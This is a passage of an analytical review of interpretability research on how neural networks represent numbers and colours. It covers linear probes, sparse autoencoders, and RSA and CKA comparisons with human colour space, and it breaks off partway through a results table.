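A probe trained on decimals did much worse on scientific notation (R² of 0.56), and a probe trained on scientific notation did worse still on decimals (0.34). The probe that reached 0.998 was trained on both notations, and it could succeed whether Mistral has one representation of magnitude or two. Suppose the magnitude of decimals varied along one direction, u, and the magnitude of numbers in scientific notation along a perpendicular direction, v. A probe using the sum u + v would read both correctly, because each notation would affect only its own term. However,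 a probe trained on one notation would then be useless on the other. The intermediate scores suggest that the representations of the two notations overlap but are not the same.

Even small errors matter when two numbers are close. When the numbers differed by less than about 15%, comparing the two predicted magnitudes was no better than guessing. So Yuchi and colleagues trained another linear probe on the activation at the end of the question, after the model had read both numbers, to say directly which was larger. It was right at least 93% of the time in every model, while the models' own answers were right 50% to 70% of the time:

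| Model | Probe | Model's answer | Answer after fine-tuning | Answer after fine-tuning with the probe's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.62% | 57.81% | 86.69% | 89.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.38% | 64.19% | 84.06% | 95.19% |
| Llama-2-7B | 98.44% | 50.81% | 94.44% | 94.56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 94.81% | 55.06% | 96.44% | 95.81% |
| Mistral-7B | 96.44% | 50.00% | 95.69% | 99.31% |
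| OLMo-2-7B | 93.50% | 53.44% | 87.75% | 90.25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.88% | 70.00% | 96.19% | 99.00% |
| Average | 96.44% | 57.33% | 91.61% | 94.83% |

The problem is less severe in larger models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, whose activations are not available for probing, answered 94.19% of the questions correctly.

### Explaining the gap between probe and answer

Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the information appears too late in the network. Accurate magnitudes appear only after several layers, and accurate comparisons later still. The model then has to copy the right numeral into its answer, and may have too few layers left to do so. In support, they found that models whose probes were more accurate in the first three layers also tended to answer more accurately. But this correlation is based on only seven models, and it could simply mean that some models are better than others at everything to do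 with numbers.

The probe may also do some of the comparing itself. If the activation contained the logarithms of the two numbers along different directions, a linear probe could subtract one from the other even if the model had never compared them. The probe learned from 8,000 labelled pairs, whereas the model was given only one solved example. As a check, we can use another probe that Yuchi and colleagues trained to predict the logarithm of the ratio of the two numbers from the same activation. If the activation held only the separate magnitudes, this probe should do about as well as the one that picks the larger number. It did in three of the models, but in the other four the probe that picks the larger number was much better on close pairs, which suggests that these models do compute a comparison.

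Some of the models' low scores come from the prompt. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama 2 switched its answers too, always choosing the number in the same position as the example's answer. Mistral and the DeepSeek model based on Llama did this to a lesser extent. A model that always picks the same position will be right about half the time no matter what it represents internally. With five examples in which the position of the answer alternated, all the models improved, and the bias disappeared in Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo 2. But the small models still did no better than chance when the numbers were within about 7% of each other, so copying the answer's position can't fully explain the low scores.

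Yuchi and colleagues trained and tested the probes on prompts without a solved example, but took the models' answers from prompts that included one. They therefore did not show that the right answer could still be decoded when a model gave the wrong one.

To test whether better representations cause better answers, they fine-tuned the models on the training pairs, with and without an additional goal:

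total loss = text loss + 0.02 × probe loss

The text loss penalises the model for wrong answers, and the probe loss penalises it when a probe reading activations 90% of the way through the layers fails to identify the larger number. The model can reduce the probe loss by making the comparison easier to decode. Ordinary fine-tuning raised average accuracy from 57.33% to 91.61%, and adding the probe loss raised it to 94.83%, removing 38% of the remaining errors. However, about half of the average gain came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and Llama 3.1 got slightly worse.

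Yuchi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models answer better because they represent the comparison better. But every explanation of the gap predicts an improvement. If the model had been computing the comparison too late, the probe loss could make it do so earlier. If the probe had been doing the comparing, the loss could train the model to do it. If the model had been copying a position, the loss would further train it to use the numbers' values. The probe's labels also contain the same information as the correct answers, so the probe loss may have helped simply by providing more feedback on the same task.

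The fine-tuning changed both the representations and how the model turns them into text, so its results can't separate these possibilities. A more decisive experiment would change the comparison inside a running model and test whether the answer changed too. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this, and that their probes show what the model represents but not whether it uses those representations.

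### The usual colour of a greyscale object

Researchers can remove colour from an image and leave the object in place, a control that is not possible for number. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva, 2026) uses this control to test whether networks represent the usual colour of an object shown in greyscale.

The researchers collected photographs of 708 kinds of object, including 50 Pokémon characters, and labelled each kind with its usual colour, chosen from a list of ten. They converted the photographs to greyscale and evened out the brightness, because pale objects are more likely to be yellow or white than purple and a probe could use this to guess the colour. For each of five vision encoders, they averaged each image's activations over its patches and trained linear probes to predict the colour from the averages. No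 kind of object appeared in both the training data and the test data.

At the best layer of each encoder, the probe correctly predicted the usual colour of 40% to 44% of the objects. Always guessing white, the most common colour, would be right 14% of the time, and probes on the original colour photographs were right roughly 76% to 82% of the time. CLIP, which was trained with captions, did no better than DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, so the result does not depend on learning objects' colours from text.

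Chen and colleagues also checked whether converting images to greyscale left any trace of the original colour. They converted pairs of images that showed the same object in its usual colour and in an unusual one, such as a blue strawberry. Probes trained to find the unusual colour did little better than always guessing the most common colour. Probes for the usual colour did clearly better than that, and about equally well on both images in a pair.

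A probe can predict an object's usual colour from the activations, but it may be using information about what the object is. The encoder might give bananas, lemons and daffodils a shared component that stands for yellow. Or it might only represent what kind of thing each object is, and the probe might learn from its labels that leafy things tend to be green. Holding back whole kinds of object from training stops the probe from memorising that lettuce is green, but it could still predict green because lettuce resembles spinach.

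To test whether the predicted colour was linked to the object, Chen and colleagues trained a second probe to name the object. They then counted how often the first probe's colour was the usual colour of the object named by the second, even when that name was wrong. In later layers, the two matched for about 55% to 65% of the objects in four of the five encoders. The predicted colour therefore tends to follow the apparent object, but the encoder does not necessarily recognise the object first and then retrieve its colour. Both probes read the same activations, so an object's resemblance to another could mislead both.

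However, the colour probe does not seem to depend on the object's exact identity. Chen and colleagues compared vision encoders before and after their training as part of a vision-language model. In mPLUG-Owl's encoder, accuracy at naming the object fell from 64.4% to 7.0%, but accuracy at naming its usual colour fell only from 43.0% to 30.8%. In Molmo's, object accuracy fell from 65.0% to 26.2% and colour accuracy from 43.9% to 36.8%. If the probe had to identify each object before naming its colour, colour accuracy should have fallen much more. I think the probe most likely relies on broad information about the kind of object, including its texture and material, and learns the rest from the colour labels.

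Chen and colleagues reasonably treat usual colour as part of what the encoder represents about an object, and do not claim that it is independent of the object. Their results could occur without a representation of yellow shared by a greyscale banana and a yellow car. A stricter test would be to train the probe on plants and test it on vehicles and animals, or to train it on patches of plain colour and test it on greyscale objects.

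The drop in the two encoders may not be a loss of information, because a linear probe can miss information that a later module can still extract. In both models, the object and its usual colour became easier to decode again in the language model that receives the encoder's output. In mPLUG-Owl, most of the recovery in object recognition happened in the module that connects the encoder to the language model.

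When asked for the typical colour of the greyscale objects, Molmo was right 44.5% of the time, about the same as a probe on its language model's activations (42.7%). mPLUG-Owl was right 25.6% of the time and PaliGemma 4.1%, although probes on these models scored 40.6% and 43.2%. PaliGemma would have scored far higher by always answering "white", so the wording or format of its answers probably explains its low score. As with the comparison of numbers, a gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's can have causes unrelated to the representation.

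### Decoding without labels

A probe can only find what the researcher has labelled. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels, by learning to rebuild activations from a dictionary of directions. For an activation x, it computes a list of feature strengths z, none of them negative, and multiplies each by its direction in the dictionary D. Training minimises

|x − zD|² + λR(z)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and R(z) is a penalty that increases with the number of active features or the strength of their activation. Some versions instead allow a fixed number of active features. Few features should be active at once because a large dataset covers many concepts but a single sentence or image usually contains only a few (*Position*, 2025). The researcher adds labels at the end, by looking at the inputs that activate each feature and trying to work out what it stands for.

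This works most naturally for properties that are either present or absent, but hue varies continuously around a circle. If the circle has radius 1, a dictionary with four directions, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, is enough for the autoencoder to rebuild every hue perfectly. A hue at 0 degrees takes one feature of strength 1, while a hue at 45 degrees takes two features of strength 0.71 each, for a total of 1.41. If the penalty is the total strength, adding directions reduces it without improving the reconstruction. With n evenly spaced directions, the highest total for any hue is 1/cos(180°/n), which is 1.08 for eight directions and 1.01 for twenty-four.

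In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained autoencoders on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling as more features divided it into shorter arcs. They worry that an autoencoder could use most of its dictionary on a few common manifolds and miss rarer properties. In one simulation, an autoencoder with 100 million features captured only 3 million properties. But when points also varied in their distance from the centre, adding features soon stopped lowering the loss. Colours vary in saturation as well as hue, which might have the same effect. The paper leaves open whether the problem occurs in real networks.

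In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using about 900 colours written as hex codes (six-character codes for screen colours), along with years, temperatures and other continuous properties. The activations for colours formed a bowl, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. A bowl fits in three dimensions, so ideally a small, fixed group of features would cover it.

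Bhalla and colleagues tested five types of autoencoder and found that, on average, rebuilding a manifold took far more features than its number of dimensions. The features also didn't divide the manifold into separate segments. Those for colour responded to overlapping ranges of hue, and many had mixed selectivity. Bhalla and colleagues call this intermediate state dilution. Someone who finds a "red feature" in such an autoencoder may have found one fragment of a representation of colour, and the number of colour features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. With a very small dictionary, the fragments can be recognisable. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) applied a similar method to the responses of the eye's cone cells, with only six directions, and obtained red, green, blue, yellow, black and white.

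When the inputs were years, most of the autoencoders had some features that responded to the last digit, so their activation repeated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. The year 1987 would then activate one feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s. This pattern may reflect how the text is split into tokens more than how the model represents time. Llama 3 splits long numerals into groups of up to three digits, so "1987" becomes "198" and "7", and Bhalla and colleagues took their activations from the last token. A feature that responds to every year ending in 7 could therefore be responding only to the token "7".

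Researchers can sometimes put the fragments back together. Bhalla and colleagues fitted a statistical model of which features tend to be active together and which exclude each other, then grouped the features with strong links of either kind. This recovered colour and temperature as separate groups without labels. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions worked less well, because features for neighbouring parts of a manifold need not point in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues consider regrouping a workaround, because features that respond to more than one concept make the groups unreliable. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) instead changes the autoencoder so that it learns blocks of directions from the start. The visual concepts this autoencoder recovered typically had two to four dimensions, and different regions within the block for faces corresponded to the eyes and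 the nose.

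## The shape of colour representations compared with human colour space

Researchers study how a network arranges colours, for example whether it places orange between red and yellow, by measuring the distances between colours inside the network and comparing them with how different those colours look to people. A probe can find colour in the network's activations without revealing this arrangement.

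### Comparing two sets of distances

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) starts with one activation vector for each colour. The researcher calculates the distance between every pair of vectors, usually the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine of the angle between them). The researcher then calculates the distances between the same pairs of colours in a reference space such as CIELAB and correlates the two lists. Spearman's correlation, a common choice, uses only the rank of each distance, so it is 1 whenever both lists put the pairs in the same order.

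Suppose a network placed six hues, spaced 60 degrees apart on the hue circle, along a straight line from red to magenta. Most neighbours would still be close together, but red and magenta, which are neighbours on the circle, would be at opposite ends. The Spearman correlation between distances on the line and distances on the circle would be 0.59, so a moderately high correlation does not show that the network's representation has the right shape.

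Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares tables of similarities. In one common version, two items at distance d have the similarity

k = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where σ is the median distance between pairs. An item's similarity to itself is 1, a pair at the median distance scores 0.61, and a pair at three times the median scores 0.01. The next step is to centre the table, by subtracting from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column and adding back the average of the whole table. The researcher then scales each table so that its squared entries add up to 1, multiplies the matching entries of the two tables, and adds the products. The result is 1 if the tables have the same pattern. For the line and the circle it is about 0.78, so CKA scores and RSA correlations are not on the same scale.

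Rotating all the activations or scaling them by the same factor changes neither measure. Neither identifies which directions represent colour or whether later layers use them. Both count every difference between two activations, including those unrelated to colour.

The diagonal of CKA's similarity tables also affects some of the results on language models. Each item is compared with itself there, so the similarity is always 1 and any two tables match. The diagonal makes up one entry in 122 for 122 colours but only one in 4,677 for 4,677 colours, which tends to give small samples higher scores. If all the items are about equally far apart in both spaces, only the diagonal stands out after centring, and the score is close to 1 whatever the items are.

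### Colour names in text-only models

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models learn the structure of colour from text. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, they used RSA and linear probes to compare models' representations of one-word colour terms with colour chips in CIELAB. Text-only models reproduced part of CIELAB's structure. Some colours matched better than others, which they attributed partly to grammar and to collocation, the tendency of certain words to occur together. A model could place "red" near "orange" because people use the two words in similar ways.

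Loyola and colleagues extended the comparison to every layer of six newer models and to several languages. Five of the models were text-only (Gemma 2 in two sizes, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5), and the sixth, PaliGemma 2, was a vision-language model. They used 8,521 plain colour names, more than half of which were English, from ten languages, and 21,364 creative names from six languages. They averaged each name's activations over its tokens and used CKA to compare the results with CIELAB.

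Scores for both kinds of name were between 0 and about 0.2. The table gives the results for the plain English names, with a separate analysis of names that contain one of the eleven basic colour terms, such as "green" or "pink":

| Model | Best score, all names | Layer of best score | Last layer, all names | Best score, with a basic term | Best score, without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.20 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
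| Gemma 2 9B | 0.22 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.22 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Loyola and colleagues describe a window in the early to middle layers where the models' geometry resembles perception. On these figures, the match with CIELAB is best at layer 0 in three of the five models. Layer 0 holds the fixed vector that the model looks up for each token, before any layer has combined the words, so the activation for "dark green" there is just the average of its tokens' vectors.

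By the last layer, the scores have fallen by 56% to 88%. Loyola and colleagues suggest that later layers lose perceptual structure in favour of predicting the next word. They also found that scores were low in layers where the activations varied mainly along a few directions, with correlations of 0.76 or more between CKA and a measure of how evenly the variation was spread. CKA may therefore have fallen because a few directions unrelated to colour came to dominate the distances, even if the colours kept their arrangement in the remaining directions. Removing the dominant directions and recalculating the scores would help decide between these explanations.

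The researchers also used 122 Munsell chips, standard colour samples with measured CIELAB coordinates. The chips scored higher than the English names, and their scores persisted into later layers. Much of the gap in scores came from the smaller sample. When the researchers cut the English names down to random sets of 122, the best scores rose to between 0.20 and 0.26 and the last-layer scores to between 0.08 and 0.17. The persistence in later layers is harder to interpret, because a text-only model cannot take a painted chip as input and the paper does not specify what text represented each one.

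### The effect of figurative names

The low overall scores average over names that identify a colour and names that barely do. In the plain English set, 62% of the names contain a basic colour term, and the rest range from "dull teal" to "shark skin". The creative set includes "the swan" and the French for "girlfriend" and "brass quartet". The name "brass quartet" could easily have been given to another colour, so no reader, human or machine, could recover the CIELAB coordinates from it. Adding such names lowers the average however much the model has learned about colour. The same researchers had already studied abstract and subjective colour language in *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs* (2023).

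The higher scores for names with a basic term may partly reflect shared words, though. All the names that contain "green" share a word, and most of them describe similar colours. This would bring the greens together at layer 0 even if the model did not represent green as closer to yellow than to red. A score of 0.4 could come from eleven clusters in no particular arrangement. Using each colour term only once, or comparing only names that share a term, would remove this effect.

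Loyola and colleagues advise readers to use CKA to compare layers, not as an absolute measure of perceptual grounding. They could have applied this advice more strictly to their own conclusion that grounding is weak. The scores show that most of the variation between colour names inside these models has little to do with CIELAB, but some smaller part of the activation could still contain an ordered representation of colour.

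### Accurate classification with weak alignment

Linear probes in the same study had a simpler task, sorting the plain names into warm colours (red to yellow) and cool colours (green to purple). Their best accuracy was 96.7% at layer 6 of Mistral, 95.0% at layer 4 of Llama and 90.8% at layer 2 of Qwen, compared with 50% by chance.

A probe can be accurate even when alignment is low, because it can use only a small part of the activation. Suppose colour accounts for 5% of the squared distance between two typical names, and their length, spelling and topic account for the other 95%. CKA would then be low, but a linear probe could still give a large weight to the direction that separates warm from cool and almost none to the others. The task also doesn't require the colours to be in order. A probe could succeed using only which colour word is present, by classifying "blue" as cool and "red"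 as warm.

Loyola and colleagues write that accuracy peaks exactly where alignment with CIELAB peaks. For all three models, however, alignment on the English names was best at layer 0. They also report a correlation of 0.70 (p = 0.035) between alignment and warm-cool accuracy across Llama's layers, using the creative names. This is one of 120 correlations they calculated for various models, tasks and measures. Fifteen (12.5%) were significant, compared with about six expected by chance. The average strength was 0.38, so their measures of geometry are a fairly poor guide to which layer a probe should read.

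### Agreement between languages

To compare languages, Loyola and colleagues took colours that had names in both languages, made a similarity table for each, and calculated the CKA between the two tables. The score is higher when words that are close in English, such as "red" and "orange", have Korean equivalents that are also close. The average score ranged from 0.56 to 0.71 across models at layer 0, and from 0.29 to 0.56 at the last layer. In the larger Gemma, it fell to 0.13 halfway through the layers and then rose to 0.47.

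The researchers conclude that the models learn a geometry of colour language, partly shared between languages, rather than one of colour perception. This is plausible, but comparing agreement of up to 0.7 between languages with alignment of about 0.2 to CIELAB exaggerates the contrast. The sets of shared colours contain only 164 Portuguese names and 200 Russian ones, and small sets tend to score higher. The diagonals of the tables also matter more in the comparison between languages. Activations have thousands of dimensions, where items tend to be at similar distances from one another, so the diagonal can stand out in both languages' tables. CIELAB has only three dimensions, and its table has stronger contrasts off the diagonal.

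Pairing the English colours with the Korean ones at random and recalculating the score would show how much agreement remains when the colours don't correspond. Shared spelling is another possible cause of the agreement, particularly at layer 0. The German "blauviolett" contains the English word "violet", and one of the Portuguese names is "navy".

### The hue loop in vision-language models

Vision-language models receive the colours themselves. Savietto and colleagues gave three of them, Qwen, InternVL and Gemma, images of a single centred square in each of 100 hues, spaced 3.6 degrees apart around the HSV wheel. They took the activations from the output of the vision component, before the language model's layers, averaged them for each hue's image, and subtracted the average over all the hues.

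The resulting vectors form a closed loop when plotted in the three directions along which they vary most. The similarity between two hues fell until they were roughly 90 degrees apart, then rose again for more distant hues. On a flat circle, it would keep falling until the hues were opposite each other, so the loop must bend through further dimensions. The greens were tightly clustered. The pattern of similarities was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations of 0.93, 0.94 and 0.98 in a representational similarity analysis.

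Savietto and colleagues then tested whether the geometry was related to the models' behaviour. Each model received one image with 4 to 12 labelled squares and another with a single colour, and had to give the label of the most similar square. The researchers measured confidence as the raw score of the chosen label minus the average score of the others. To predict it, they used the similarity between the target and the chosen colour, minus the average similarity between the target and the other colours. They calculated this once from the models' own vectors and once from distance on the HSV wheel:

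| Model | Correlation with confidence, model's vectors | Correlation with confidence, HSV | Choices predicted, model's vectors | Choices predicted, HSV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.84 | 0.66 | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| InternVL | 0.82 | 0.63 | 70.9% | 71.6% |
| Gemma | 0.78 | 0.60 | 69.6% | 67.1% |

The models' vectors predicted confidence much better, but they predicted which square a model chose barely better. The confidence result is good evidence that the geometry is not specific to the images that produced it, because the vectors came from images of single squares and the confidence came from crowded images. This evidence is correlational, although the same study also changed models' answers by steering with colour vectors.

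### Testing whether language warps the loop

When they present the loop, Savietto and colleagues claim that it "confirms" a map of colour warped by the language model's discrete tokens, with greens close together because English has one word for a wide range of them. Their conclusion is more cautious and leaves open whether the structure comes from the language model or arises without it.

HSV is a poor baseline for this claim because equal steps on its wheel do not look equally large. Converting three steps of 30 degrees to CIELAB shows how uneven they are:

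| Step on the HSV wheel | CIELAB distance |
|---|---|
| Yellowish green (90°) to green (120°) | 19 |
| Cyan (180°) to sky blue (210°) | 95 |
| Blue (240°) to violet (270°) | 17 |

Straight-line distances in CIELAB only roughly match perceived colour differences at this range, but a fivefold difference is too large to dismiss. A model that spaced colours as people see them, with no influence from words, would also cluster the greens. This is an inference from the experiment's design, since the researchers did not compare the loop with CIELAB. The same point applies to the results on confidence, where the models' vectors outperformed a measure that does not match human perception well either.

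A CIELAB baseline would help to separate the two explanations. If CIELAB distances predicted both the clustering and the models' confidence as well as the vectors do, language would not be needed to explain either. If the greens still clustered among hues chosen to be equally far apart in CIELAB, colour words would be a good candidate explanation. The step from blue to violet is an especially useful test because it is as small in CIELAB as the step between the two greens, but crosses from "blue" towards "purple". Blue and violet should therefore cluster if the vectors follow perceptual spacing, but not if colour words warp that spacing.

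The agreement between the three models can't settle the question, because all three received the same HSV hues and learned from images paired with human language. Language may have influenced even the activations taken before the language model's layers, since the vision component may already have been trained with text.

### Colour categories in object-recognition networks

In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) looked for colour categories in a network that had never learned to name colours. They used ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They kept its weights but replaced its output layer with a new one, which they trained to sort images of a coloured word into between four and nine classes. Each class was a narrow band of hues on the HSV wheel. They then tested hues from the whole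 wheel and noted where the answer switched between classes.

The researchers repeated this with 150 positions of the bands for each number of classes, training 900 output layers. Many of the borders stayed at about seven places on the wheel when the bands moved. They would have moved with the bands if the network represented hue as an evenly spaced continuum. The pattern overlapped by 74% with a simulation of a network trained directly on seven colour categories and by 48% with a simulation in which the borders moved freely.

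Ten people, including two of the study's authors, did a similar matching task on a tablet. Their colour borders largely agreed with the network's, and green was the broadest region for both. A broad green region on the HSV wheel therefore doesn't require a language model, which weakens the case that language causes the clustering in vision-language models. The ImageNet photographs do have human labels, but these name objects rather than colours.

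Stable borders are also limited evidence of distinct categories, because uneven spacing between colours can by itself keep a border fairly stable. If a network places the greens close together and leaves a wide gap between green and cyan, the midpoint between a green band and a cyan band will usually fall in the gap, even when the bands move. Applying the same procedure to CIELAB coordinates instead of activations would show how many of the seven borders uneven spacing could explain.

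De Vries and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The borders were similar when the researchers varied the brightness of the images. The researchers also trained the same kind of network on the same photographs to distinguish natural from man-made scenes. Some of that network's borders were stable too, but they did not divide the wheel as people do. The colours in the photographs therefore can't be the whole explanation, though grouping those colours with a standard clustering method reproduced some of the borders.

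### Which kinds of training give human-like categories

*Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception* (Akbarinia, 2025) compared more networks, 28 in all, using a different test. A linear classifier was trained to find the odd one out of four images that were identical except for the colour of a shape. Akbarinia then gave it sets with no right answer. Two shapes had the test colour, and the other two had typical colours from different categories, such as blue and green. If the classifier picked the green shape as the odd one out, the test colour counted as blue. Akbarinia compared the results with human colour names for 209 Munsell chips in eight categories.

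Networks trained only to recognise objects matched people's colour categories on up to 76% of the chips. The image layers of CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, reached 89%, and matching the images to sentences with colour names raised this to 95%. Akbarinia concludes that most of human colour categorisation can emerge from vision alone and that language accounts for most of the rest. But assigning each chip to the nearest typical colour by its red, green and blue values matched people's categories 68% of the time. Training on objects added at most eight points, although the simple method did far worse when Akbarinia counted only confident answers. CLIP's training images also differ in number and variety from those of the object-recognition networks, so the captions may not fully explain its advantage.

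The other 24 networks allow a cleaner comparison because they had the same architecture and learned from the same images, mostly of indoor scenes. Those trained to recognise objects or other meaningful parts of a scene had the most human-like categories, scoring up to 82%, followed by those trained on three-dimensional tasks such as judging depth. Networks that reproduced their input, removed noise or found edges in the flat image scored close to chance, and the lowest score was 16%. When Akbarinia compared how often each typical colour won, instead of only which won most often, the networks were more alike, except for those trained on flat-image tasks, so small differences in a continuous representation can evidently produce quite different categories.

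In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) reached a nearly opposite result by comparing graded colour names. Their reference is a model of human colour naming with 86 overlapping categories, built from a survey of 2,496 people. A colour can belong partly to "red" and partly to "dark red", so each colour has a list of 86 membership values. They measured the cosine distances between these lists for 330 Munsell chips and used RSA to compare them with distances inside eleven transformer vision encoders.

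Colours with similar names also tend to be close together in CIELAB, so a network could match the naming model merely by following CIELAB. Igali and Shamoi therefore calculated a partial correlation:

p = (r_mf − r_ml × r_fl) / √((1 − r_ml²)(1 − r_fl²))

Here m stands for the network, f for the naming model and l for CIELAB. If the network correlated at 0.6 with both references and the references correlated with each other at 0.7, the result would be 0.32. About half of the original match would remain after allowing for CIELAB. The results for chips shown as shaded spheres were:

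| Training | Encoders | Match with graded names | Match after allowing for CIELAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in hidden parts of images | 2 | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.47 |
| Images alone, without labels (DINOv2) | 2 | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Object labels | 2 | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Captions | 5 | 0.44 to 0.56 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

Masked autoencoders, which are trained to fill in hidden parts of images, had the closest match, and encoders trained with captions had no general advantage over the rest. But when Igali and Shamoi reduced each chip to its dominant category and measured how well the encoders separated the categories, the results hardly differed between types of training.

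Using the naming model as the reference may explain some of the masked autoencoders' lead. The naming model calculates its membership values from hue, saturation and intensity, which are simple functions of a pixel's red, green and blue values, and a masked autoencoder learns to reproduce pixels. The similarity between them that CIELAB doesn't account for could therefore come from their closeness to pixel values rather than from human colour categories. Controlling for distances between pixel values as well as CIELAB distances would test this.

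The uniform colour chips may also favour masked autoencoders. On natural photographs, probes on encoders trained with captions were 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate for the main object's colour than for the background's, while probes on masked autoencoders showed almost no difference. An encoder that represents mainly objects may not preserve the exact shade of a plain surface.

The two studies also measure different things. Akbarinia trained a classifier, which could give more weight to the directions that separate colours, and recorded only the winning category. RSA does not reweight directions, and it counts small differences within a category. An encoder could therefore place the borders between colour names where people do but space the shades within each category differently, or the reverse. The training tasks differ too. Reproducing a complete image is easier than filling in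 missing parts and may teach a network less about objects.

### Perceptual and linguistic accounts

On a perceptual account, networks arrange colours as people do because both learn from the same visible world, where some colour differences are more useful than others. On a linguistic account, networks learn this arrangement from the way people's words divide up colours. Both accounts could be true, since words could sharpen an arrangement that vision had already produced.

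Research on people offers evidence both that colour categories can exist without language and that language influences them. De Vries and colleagues cite studies in which infants who could not yet talk paid more attention to colour changes that crossed a category border than to changes within a category. They also describe a patient who could sort colours into categories but had difficulty naming them. *Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search* tested speakers of English and of Himba, whose colour terms differ. In a search for one odd hue among twelve similar ones, each group showed category effects at the borders between its own language's colour terms.

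Among networks, those trained without words give the perceptual account its strongest support. Masked autoencoders and DINOv2 match human colour names, and this match cannot come from captions or labels. Text-only models are trained without images, so any match they have with CIELAB must come from how people write about colour. But that match isn't purely linguistic, because people's use of colour words partly reflects what they see.

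Colour borders that exist in one language but not another would distinguish the accounts better than a general resemblance to CIELAB. Russian, for example, has separate basic terms for dark blue ("siniy") and light blue ("goluboi"). If language sets the borders, a vision encoder trained on Russian captions should place these blues further apart than one trained on English captions for the same images. If the borders come from vision, the distance should be the same in both encoders.

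## The shape of number representations: line, logarithm, digits or circles

Researchers have given four accounts of how a language model encodes the value of a numeral such as "347". Two of them place numbers along a single direction v, either evenly or with logarithmic spacing. If h(x) is the activation for the number x and h₀ is a fixed starting point, they are:

line: h(x) = h₀ + x·v

logarithm: h(x) = h₀ + log(x)·v

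On the digit account, the model stores each decimal digit on a circle of its own. The digit d is at the point

(cos(2πd/10), sin(2πd/10))

so neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart, and 9 is next to 0. The remaining account is a periodic code, which represents a number by its positions on several circles, each of which repeats after a fixed period T, such as 2, 5 or 10:

(cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T))

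The circle with period 10 is the same as the circle for the units digit, but the digit and circle accounts differ on the other circles. The tens digit stays at 3 from 30 to 39 and then jumps to 4, whereas the position on a circle with period 100 moves slightly with every number.

The accounts disagree about which of the numbers 9, 10 and 19 are close together. The table gives the distances, using natural logarithms, circles of radius 1, and 09 for 9:

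| Account | 9 to 10 | 9 to 19 | 10 to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Logarithm | 0.105 | 0.747 | 0.642 |
| Circles for the tens and units digits | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| One circle with period 10 | 0.62 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 | 2.40 | 0.62 | 2.46 |

On both a line and a logarithmic scale, 9 and 10 are closer to each other than either is to 19. When represented by their digits, 9 and 10 share no digits, while 19 shares one with each of them. On a circle with period 10, 9 and 19 are at the same point, so a periodic code needs at least one longer period to tell them apart.

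### Reading values with a linear probe

Researchers usually cite evidence from probes for the line. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2 a set of 9,000 addition questions, with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict a number's logarithm, because the numbers covered such a wide range. "Linearly" in the title means that a linear formula can read the value from the activation, not that the numbers are evenly spaced. The probe would fit a logarithmic scale better than an even one, but a good fit does not prove logarithmic spacing, because a probe with thousands of weights can combine many separate clues, such as a number's length and its first digit.

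The probes' R² was high at every layer but, as with the probes of Yuchi and colleagues, the number of digits alone would be enough to produce a high R². In the first layer of the smaller Llama 2, the probe's predictions formed bands according to the number of digits, but by layer 10 they were much closer to the true values. The probes also did better on the real numbers than on random numbers of the same length, so their predictions depended on more than length.

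The predictions were still imprecise, with fewer than half within 1% of the true number at every layer. Zhu and colleagues also tried a nonlinear probe with an extra layer of 256 units, but it had no clear advantage. They conclude that the encoding is linear or nearly so, but they leave open the possibility that the models have a more exact encoding that their probes missed.

### Spacing along the main direction

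*Number Representations in LLMs* (AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2025) looked for logarithmic spacing using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of activations varies most, without using the numbers' values. The study applied PCA to activations for numbers up to 20 and for groups of numbers around larger powers of ten. Each prompt contained a few examples of a number set equal to itself, followed by the test number and an equals sign. The activations were taken at that last equals sign.

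They then averaged the positions of the numbers in each group and fitted a formula to the gaps between successive groups:

gap i = α × βⁱ

On an evenly spaced line, each gap would be ten times the one before, so β would be 10. On a logarithmic scale, the gaps would be equal and β would be 1. A β below 1 means large numbers are even more compressed than on a logarithmic scale. As a control, AlQuabeh and colleagues repeated the procedure with random strings of letters that had about as many tokens as the numbers. The table shows the results for the layer of each model where the main direction accounted for the most variance. The order score is a Spearman correlation with the correct order.

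| Model | Order, numbers | β, numbers | Order, letters | β, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
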